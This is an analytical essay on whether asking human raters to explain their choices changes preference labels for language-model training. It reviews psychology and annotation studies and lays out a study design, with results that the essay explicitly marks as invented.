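Two years later, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, used a standard that didn't depend on experts. Forty-three female students looked at five posters: two paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous pictures of animals. A random half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone rated the posters and was then allowed to take one home.

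Twenty of the 21 students who hadn't written about the posters (95%) took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64%). With so few students, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 percentage points. The average ratings differed in the same direction. Students who had written about the posters rated both paintings about a point lower on a nine-point scale, and the three humorous posters between one and just over two points higher.

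The students' reasons suggest why. For the humorous posters, they listed about two things they liked and one they disliked. For the paintings, the numbers were more even, at 1.6 and 1.2. It seems easier to explain the appeal of a cat perched on a rope than that of a Monet. Each student's later ratings correlated at 0.93 with the attitude her reasons implied.

That correlation could mislead a researcher who saw only the students who gave reasons. Their reasons predicted their ratings almost perfectly, which might suggest that the reasons explained how students in general choose posters. But students who weren't asked for reasons nearly all chose paintings, whose merits people found harder to list. The request may have led the students who received it, and only them, to base their ratings on the reasons they gave.

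Fear of criticism is an unlikely explanation, because the students expected nobody to read what they wrote. The instructions said that the writing was meant to organise their thoughts and that they wouldn't have to hand it in. The experimenter later dropped the pages in a bin, although the researchers collected and coded them. Search workers, in contrast, knew they were submitting their excerpts. The poster study is therefore fairly direct evidence that trying to put reasons into words can change a choice even when people expect nobody to read them.

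About 25 days later, another experimenter telephoned the students and asked, among other things, whether they had hung their poster and how much they liked it. Those who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied than those who had not. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the reasons had faded and the students had returned to their usual way of seeing the posters, so they regretted choices based on those reasons.

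This explanation fits only part of the data. It predicts regret mainly among students who took a humorous poster, and they were the least satisfied. But students who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied (-0.10) than those who took a painting without giving reasons (0.23). Because the students chose their own posters, these subgroups differ in more than whether they were asked for reasons, and only six of the students who took a humorous poster after giving reasons answered the telephone questions. The evidence for the overall drop in satisfaction is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it.

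### When reasons help and when they distort

Careful thought does not necessarily make choices worse. Newell and Shanks describe an experiment with almost 400 participants that tested the popular claim that people make better complex decisions when something distracts them from thinking. About 60% chose the best option whether they deliberated or not. They didn't have to write reasons, so the result doesn't contradict the poster study, but it suggests that the harm there came from searching for words rather than from thinking.

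The results of the search task and the jam task probably differ because giving a reason is more like making the judgment in the search task. A worker who has to find a sentence showing that a page is relevant must look for relevant content, which she should be doing anyway. A student explaining why she likes a jam has to put a taste into words, and she can do that without tasting any more carefully.

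Asking for reasons can improve some preference labels, but it may shift others toward whatever is easiest to explain. Suppose a rater is checking an answer about the original price of an item that costs 80 after a 20% discount. To explain why the answer is right, she has to do the calculation, which should help if she knows how percentages work. If she adds 20% of 80 and gets 96 instead of 100, she will confidently explain the wrong method. A rater comparing two condolence messages may prefer one because it feels sincere. When asked for a reason, she might notice that the other offers three practical suggestions, which are easier to mention than sincerity, and change her mind.

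Wilson and colleagues expect little distortion when the features people can name are also the ones that matter. They give the example of a can opener, which people have only a few plausible reasons to like, and those are probably the real ones. The same may be true of code that either runs or fails, while humour and tone are more like the posters.

Being asked for reasons may change people's ratings less when they know the subject well. Among students who had taken fewer art courses, those who gave reasons rated the paintings 5.56 on average, compared with 7.39 for those who didn't. Among students who had taken more, the averages were 6.50 and 6.25. Wilson and colleagues think knowledgeable people hold more consistent beliefs, so whichever reasons come to mind support the same judgment. But they had data on art courses for only 35 students, the difference between the two groups was not clearly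 significant, and there was no such difference in which poster students chose. These results are a reason to test experts and crowdworkers separately, but they don't establish that experts' labels stay the same when they are asked for reasons.

The kind of question matters too. Wilson and colleagues cite studies in which people who concentrated on their feelings, without explaining them, didn't show the same disruption. Ericsson and Simon similarly distinguished saying one's thoughts aloud from explaining them to someone. Asking raters "How did each response strike you?" may therefore change their labels less than asking "Why is this one better?", though the answers will also reveal less about their reasons.

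Repetition doesn't seem to remove the effect. In another study that Wilson and colleagues mention, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did it once. A researcher therefore can't assume that raters will return to their ordinary habits after a few practice pairs.

Researchers also can't avoid the problem simply by asking raters for their reasons at the moment of choice. In their 2014 review, Newell and Shanks recommend asking people about their decisions while they make them, provided that the question doesn't influence the decision. Researchers still need to find out whether preference labels meet that condition.

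Raters may not always have an existing preference that a request for reasons could distort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the task. In two datasets, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts when the most inconsistent raters were left out. If a rater has no settled view of two responses, the request for a reason is one more cue, and the label she gives with it is no more or less genuine than the one she would give without it. The developer then has to decide whether the labels should represent, for example, a user's quick reaction or a judgment after some thought.

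### Checklists and the wording of the question

Asking raters to mark errors can change their judgments, even if they aren't asked for reasons. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers score responses for overall quality, while a second group marked errors such as repetition and false claims before giving an overall score. For almost every type of error, the second group's scores correlated more strongly with the marked errors than the first group's did. The researchers call this priming, meaning that the checklist drew attention to the errors and so gave them more influence on the score.

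Priming may not explain the whole increase, because the second group's marks and scores came from the same people, whereas the first group's scores were compared with other people's marks. If a rater in the second group wrongly thought that a response was off topic, she would both mark the error and lower her score, which strengthens the correlation. To separate this effect from priming, the researchers could have compared both groups' scores with errors marked by independent experts.

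The average scores out of 5 are less open to this objection.

| Source of the text | Scored without the checklist | Scored after the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Reference texts | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

Falcon ranked slightly ahead of MPT when raters had no checklist and behind it when they did. The change makes sense, because crowdworkers had marked more errors of most types in Falcon's texts than in MPT's, including irrelevance and poor formatting. The reference texts, which came with the source datasets, fell from third place to last when raters used the checklist. The paper reports that these texts had the lowest quality scores, but that was true only among raters who had filled in the checklist. These differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them. Still, a developer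 choosing between Falcon and MPT might have picked a different model depending on whether the rating form included the checklist.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) used random assignment to test changes to the labelling task. Participants compared two routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. One route might have collected more points so far, while the other showed better driving and would lead to a higher final score, so participants could reasonably prefer either.

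Some participants saw how many points each route had earned, and others saw how far its moves fell short of the best possible ones, with about 40 people in each group. Nobody told them to use this information, but their choices moved towards whichever figure they saw. Training people to calculate one of the two figures also shifted their choices, with ten people in each group.

Changing only the question had a smaller effect. People asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" chose the route with more points significantly more often than people asked "Which path do you prefer?". Those asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" chose the better-driven route slightly more often, but not significantly so. Each group had nine people, so one or two unusual participants could have caused much of either difference.

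In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping to make them think about where the vehicle would end up. Instead, the significant shift was towards good decision-making. Even people who design a question to influence answers can fail to predict its effect. A labelling team that adds "because it is more accurate, clearer or more complete" to a form can't be sure whether the phrase will change raters' choices, or in which direction.

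The experiment also gives some evidence that training carries over. People who learned to count points in one game still gave more weight to points when they judged routes in a different game. Training in the harder measure, which compares each move with the best possible one, didn't carry over in the same way, and participants who received it also reported more trouble staying focused. A rater who has practised writing reasons about accuracy may keep looking for accuracy when no longer asked for reasons, but this is more likely if the habit is easy to keep.

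### What carries over to preference labels

None of these experiments randomly assigned raters of language model responses to explain their preference labels or not. Hosking and colleagues studied the closest subject, but they tested a checklist. Any prediction about whether writing rationales changes the labels therefore has to combine results from other tasks.

The gain from excerpts is most likely to carry over to factual questions if raters have to quote a claim and say how they tested it. It will probably be smaller than 15 points for raters who have passed an entry test, since there are fewer careless people to deter or drive away. The evidence for a general request such as "explain your choice" is much weaker. The poster result is most relevant to creative writing, advice and conversation, where people may respond to something they can't easily name. But the shift could be smaller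 there too, because raters usually compare two texts that remain on the screen, and a text may be easier to describe than a painting.

If these predictions are right, a study that collects a rationale for every label will underestimate some of the heuristics raters use in ordinary labelling and overestimate others. On factual questions, some raters will check claims they would normally have taken on trust, so raters will seem to rely on a confident tone less than they usually do. On matters of taste, raters will lean towards features they can describe, such as lists, detail and length, so these will seem more influential than they usually are. But asking for a rationale could instead lead raters to penalise length, as it may have done in the rewriting experiment, because "too long" is easy to write.

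Asking for reasons could change labels even if the overall results were the same with and without the request. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose the wrong answer when nobody asks for a reason. When asked, ten of those 70 do the sum and switch to the right answer, while ten of the other 30 find the wrong answer easier to defend and switch to it. The number of wrong answers is still 70, although 20 people have changed their labels.

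## A worked study that separates mistaken labels from preferences

A researcher who wants to learn whether asking for reasons changes preference labels has to randomly assign some raters to explain their labels and others not to. Planting errors in some responses can also help the researcher distinguish labels from raters who missed an error from labels that reflect taste. The study described here is invented, including its design and results. Figures from real research appear with their source.

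### The pairs

The researcher writes 80 factual questions (an invented number, like the others in this design). Each question has a correct response and a response with one planted error, such as the jacket that cost 96 dollars instead of 100. Two experts confirm that the wrong response contains only that error and the correct response contains none.

The wrong response comes in four versions, one for each combination of tone (plain or assertive) and length (short or long). The assertive versions add words such as "definitely". The long versions restate the question and repeat points without adding claims, which would give raters more to check. The correct response stays the same throughout, and its tone and length fall in between. If raters choose the wrong response more often in one version than another, tone or length must be the cause, because all four versions contain the same error.

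Each rater judges 20 of these pairs, five in each version, and never sees a question twice. She also judges four style pairs, in which both responses are correct and only tone or length differs. The guidelines tell her to choose the correct response and to follow her own taste only when the two are equally correct.

Planted errors are necessary because disagreement between raters is a poor sign that someone made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined pairs on which raters disagreed in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and recorded one or more likely causes for each. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, while errors and other faulty output were a cause in only 14% and 24%. Other common causes were formatting, creative taste and unclear prompts.

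However, Zhang and colleagues inferred these causes by reading the pairs. If one rater caught an error in a long answer and another missed it, a reader who also missed it might attribute the disagreement to length. A researcher who planted the error would avoid this mistake because they would already know the error was there.

### The comparison groups

After raters accept the work and read the same introduction, a computer assigns each of them to a group. The label-only group chooses a response in each pair and writes nothing. The reason-after group chooses, and the software locks the label before showing a new page with a request for a reason of one or two sentences. The reason-before group writes its reason first and then chooses. The unrelated-writing group chooses, has its label locked, and then writes one or two sentences about a photograph. In a pilot study, raters used about as many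 words for the photograph as for a reason.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Reason-after and label-only, first pair | Nothing but chance, because neither group expects a request |
| Reason-after and label-only, later pairs | Explaining earlier labels and expecting to explain more, plus the extra time and writing |
| Unrelated-writing and label-only, later pairs | The extra time and writing alone |
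| Reason-after and unrelated-writing, later pairs | Explaining labels, with the amount of writing held equal |
| Reason-before and reason-after, later pairs | Writing the reason before choosing instead of afterwards |

In the reason-after group, an unannounced request for a reason can't affect a rater's first label, because she has already locked it. Until then, she has done exactly what a label-only rater has done. From the second pair onwards, she expects to explain her label, and locking it stops her from revising it but doesn't remove that expectation.

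In an experiment reported in *Asking follow-up probes for selected responses in survey scales can affect responses*, Wright (2026) gave 1,048 people twelve yes-or-no style questions about their mental health. Half also had to describe an example whenever their answer suggested a problem. On the first question, 38.1% of this half gave such an answer, compared with 38.2% of the others. By the tenth question, 16.6% of those asked for examples did so, compared with 43.5% of the others.

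Wright's main explanation is that people learned to give the answer that let them skip the writing. The invented study removes this incentive by asking for a reason whichever response the rater picks, so its labels should drift much less. Wright had also told everyone beforehand that half of them would get follow-up questions, which could have affected both groups' first answers equally. To avoid this, the introduction should say only that some tasks involve writing, and the researcher should explain the rest afterwards.

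Wright paid everyone $2, although people with follow-up questions took 7.2 minutes on average and the others took 3.0. Paying by the hour compensates people for the extra time, but careless raters may still leave when they see a text box. The researcher should therefore report how many people left each group. The unrelated-writing group is a useful comparison because it should lose about as many people who dislike writing as the rationale group does.

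### Surprise requests

Another group is asked for a reason after only three of its 24 pairs. Hadler (2025) recounts in *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing* that the sociologist Howard Schuman proposed a similar method for surveys in 1966, in which interviewers asked a random subset of people to explain an answer they had just given.

In the invented study, these raters are asked for a reason three times, at random points: once between the 6th and 10th pairs, once between the 13th and 17th, and once between the 20th and 24th. Until the first request, they work just like the label-only group, so each rater gives eight unaffected labels on average, and the researcher gets a reason for the last of them.

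The first surprise may change how raters approach the remaining pairs. In an experiment in *Attribute amnesia is greatly reduced with novel stimuli*, people repeatedly reported where a target letter had appeared, then unexpectedly had to name its colour. Only 10 of 21 named it correctly, but all 21 did on the next trial. *Flexibility Retained*, which used a similar task, points out that later trials differ from the surprise trial only in that people expect the question.

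Raters might similarly start preparing reasons after one request. But they will get only two more requests in the remaining 16 or so pairs, so preparing a reason for every pair is hardly worth the effort. Surprise requests therefore reduce the problem but don't remove it. The researcher can check how much of it remains by comparing these raters' later labels with those of the label-only group.

When the question came as a surprise, 11 of the 21 people couldn't name a colour they had just seen. A rater who didn't expect to explain her choice may likewise remember less about it, and delay makes this worse. In Hadler's experiment, people who got their follow-up questions later took longer to recall the original question and, in free-text answers, relied more on cues from questions they had answered in between. The request for an explanation should therefore come immediately after the software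 locks the label.

### How many raters the study needs

Suppose label-only raters choose the correct response 65% of the time, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 70%. The usual formula for the number of labels in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.65 and $p_2$ is 0.70. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the study's power, the chance of detecting the rise if it is real, at 80%. The result is about 1,370 labels per group.

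This formula treats every label as independent, but labels from one rater tend to resemble each other. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the reasons for this from other sources of error:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

$Y_{ijt}$ is the label that rater $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the true label. $\beta_j$ represents the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ the rater's lasting tendencies, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ passing lapses such as tiredness. All groups in the invented study judge the same pairs, so difficult items affect them equally. The rater's lasting tendencies make her labels alike.

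Suppose the correlation between two labels from the same rater is 0.05. This would happen if raters' true accuracy varied around 65% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With 20 labels per rater, the researcher has to multiply the sample by

$$1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.05 = 1.95$$

Each group therefore needs about 2,680 labels, or 134 raters. The four main groups need 536 raters, and a surprise group of the same size brings the total to 670. If each rater gave 40 labels instead of 20, each group would still need about 101 raters, and the number of labels per group would rise to about 4,050. If the correlation were 0.10, each group would need about 200 raters with 20 labels each.

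These numbers are for one comparison, which the researcher should name in advance. If three comparisons matter equally, a standard correction for multiple tests raises the requirement to about 179 raters per group.

Testing whether a request for reasons weakens the effect of tone is harder, because the researcher must compare two differences. With 134 raters per group, the study has 80% power to detect a change of about 7 percentage points in that effect. This calculation assumes that tone sways all raters about equally. If it doesn't, the researcher can simulate the study many times under different assumptions, as Wright did to choose a sample size.

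### Reading the results

The table gives invented percentages of correct choices. The last four columns divide the 20 pairs by the tone and then by the length of the wrong response.

| Group | First pair | All 20 pairs | Plain | Assertive | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 64 | 65 | 73 | 57 | 66 | 64 |
| Unrelated-writing | 65 | 66 | 74 | 58 | 67 | 65 |
| Reason-after | 66 | 70 | 74 | 66 | 71 | 69 |
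| Reason-before | 72 | 72 | 75 | 69 | 73 | 71 |

Raters who had to give a reason after each label chose correctly 5 percentage points more often than label-only raters, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The unrelated-writing group did barely better than the label-only group, so extra time and writing probably don't explain the gain. Reason-before raters were right slightly more often than reason-after raters, but within the margin of error. The differences on the first pair, where each percentage comes from only 134 labels, are also within the margin of error.

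Nearly all the gain came from pairs with an assertive wrong response. An assertive tone lowered correct choices by 16 points in the label-only group, from 73% to 57%, but by only 8 points in the reason-after group. The difference between these two drops has a margin of error of about 5 points, so its size is uncertain. Length lowered correct choices by 2 points in every group, too little for this study to distinguish from no effect.

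Rationales from the reason-after group would therefore understate how much tone affects ordinary labels. Each group gave 1,340 labels on pairs with an assertive wrong response. Tone added about 214 wrong choices in the label-only group but 107 in the reason-after group. Even if every rater knew her reasons and reported them honestly, the rationales would miss half of the mistakes due to tone, because asking for reasons had prevented those mistakes. The surprise group's first reasons are a better guide to ordinary labelling, although there are only 134 of them. If 10% cited tone as proof, the margin of error would be about 5 points.

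The style pairs help show whether tone misled raters or they simply liked it. Suppose label-only raters chose the assertive response in 55% of style pairs where only tone differed. Under the logistic model, a preference of that strength would lower the share of correct choices from 73% to about 69%. The actual share was 57%. Tone must have caused most of the remaining 12-point drop by hiding the error or by helping raters decide which of two conflicting answers to believe. Those choices are mistakes because the guidelines asked for the correct response.

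This estimate is rough because it assumes that liking is equally strong whether or not a response is wrong. The 55% also comes from only 268 labels, so the true figure could be as high as 61%. Even then, correct choices would fall only to about 63%.

### Labels without a stable preference

A rater who chooses between two correct responses may prefer one, or may have no preference and pick one only because she has to. Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot, and from a measurement artifact, such as a score from someone who misunderstood the task. Genuine preferences should stay fairly stable when raters are asked the same question at another time or in different words.

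One participant in the PRISM dataset scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant's scores for identical text differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected cases with large changes, these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

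In the invented study, raters judge the four style pairs again a week later, with the responses on opposite sides of the screen. Suppose they make the same choice 80% of the time. That could mean that 60% of raters have fixed preferences and the rest guess. It could also mean that every rater leans towards one response in each pair and chooses it about 89% of the time. Four repeated pairs per rater are too few to tell which raters have stable preferences. Stability also doesn't prove that a rater cares about the content, because someone who always picks the longer response will be consistent too.

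A developer might want to discard inconsistent raters. When Ghafouri and colleagues did so in *PluriHarms* (2026), 18.6% of majority harm verdicts changed. Americans in this dataset rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts in English. They didn't compare responses, so the 18.6% isn't an estimate of how many preference labels would change.

The figure may also overstate the effect of filtering alone. In simulated panels of five raters, 17 verdicts changed when the panels contained only the more consistent raters, and 11 changed when they contained only the less consistent ones. The total is 28 of the dataset's 150 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to include both. If it does, removing the less consistent raters changed only the first 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

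A rater who was inconsistent in this analysis may still have had an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each rater's scores varied across prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of that rater's scores. Someone who carefully distinguished mild prompts from serious ones could therefore look inconsistent. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the panels stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

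### A sorting rule for single labels

The group results show how often tone misleads raters, but not which labels it changed. In the reason-after group, raters chose an assertive wrong response 456 times, and they would have made about 349 of those choices even if the tone had been plain. Tone therefore changed roughly a quarter of the choices, and only the rationale offers any clue about whether it changed a particular label.

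The researcher can check the rationale for each wrong choice for a false claim, then for a surface feature offered as proof of correctness, then for a statement of taste, and sort the choice into the first category that fits. The examples and counts below are invented and cover the reason-after group's 804 wrong choices.

| Content of the rationale | Example | What one can conclude | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
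| A false claim | "80 plus 20% is 96, so A is right." | The rater believed the error when she wrote this. | 241 |
| A surface feature as proof | "A is so sure that it must be right." | She justified her choice with a heuristic, so the label is weak evidence of correctness. | 80 |
| A taste, with no factual error | "I like that A explains each step." | She says she values explanation, but may not have noticed the error. | 161 |
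| Nothing traceable | "A is better." | The choice was wrong, for an unknown reason. | 322 |

None of these categories proves what decided the label. A rationale that states a taste is clear evidence that the rater put it above correctness only if she also acknowledges the error, as in "96 is wrong, but A explains it better." That rater misunderstood or rejected the guidelines, and a better way to check facts wouldn't change her choice. If a rater states a taste without acknowledging the error, the researcher can ask her at the end of the session what the jacket originally cost. An answer of 96 suggests that she missed the error. An answer of 100 is less informative, because she may have done the sum for the first time when asked.

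Suppose 30 of the 80 rationales in the second row cite a confident tone. Tone added about 107 wrong choices in this group, so it changed the choices of at least 77 raters whose rationales don't cite it as proof. Their labels must be elsewhere in the table, perhaps under a false claim that a confident response made believable.

The same rule can identify choices that were correct by luck. If a rater chooses B because "B sounds more certain", her label is right, but her method would fail when the wrong response sounds more certain.

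Raters themselves can help sort doubtful cases. For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation made sense, including their own, without seeing who had written it. They accepted 88.6% of their own. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

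In one item, a text gave the price of newspaper inserts as low as 5 or 6 cents. One person had said this contradicted a claim that they can cost as much as $5, but later rejected that explanation, since a low price for some inserts doesn't rule out a high price for others. Two of the other three people accepted it, so a majority vote would have missed an error that the person who made it later recognised. People could also have changed their minds because the other explanations persuaded them, so rejecting an explanation doesn't prove that it was originally a mistake. For preference labels, this method would work best on questions of fact, since a rater whose taste has changed after a month hasn't made a mistake.

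### When a heuristic counts as a mistake

A label in the invented study can be called mistaken because the guidelines required raters to choose the correct response. In ordinary labelling, whether the same choice is a mistake depends on which of Coyne's three roles the label serves.

When labels are evidence about a fact, such as a medicine's dose, using a heuristic is a fault if it makes the labels less reliable than a check the rater could have made. The developer can correct these labels by comparing them with a reference answer. But labels can also be evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether an expression is offensive. In that case, a rater's quick reaction to tone may be what the developer wants to measure, and there is no reference answer to compare it with.

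If raters are meant to apply the developer's judgment, their label is mistaken when the developer would have chosen differently. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI said it was aligning the model to "our preferences" and tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. A developer who wants short answers can overrule a rater who prefers long ones, even if the rater checked every fact.

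If labels carry authority, they count because the raters represent the public, so the developer can't discard a choice merely because it reflects a taste for confident answers. Coyne thinks this role suits questions such as whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. But a rater, like a voter, can still be wrong about a fact her choice depends on.

Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for qualities that call for different roles. The jacket rater would give one label for accuracy and another for style. The developer could correct the accuracy label. On style, Coyne generally favours the developer's judgment, though a developer might also want to know what users like.
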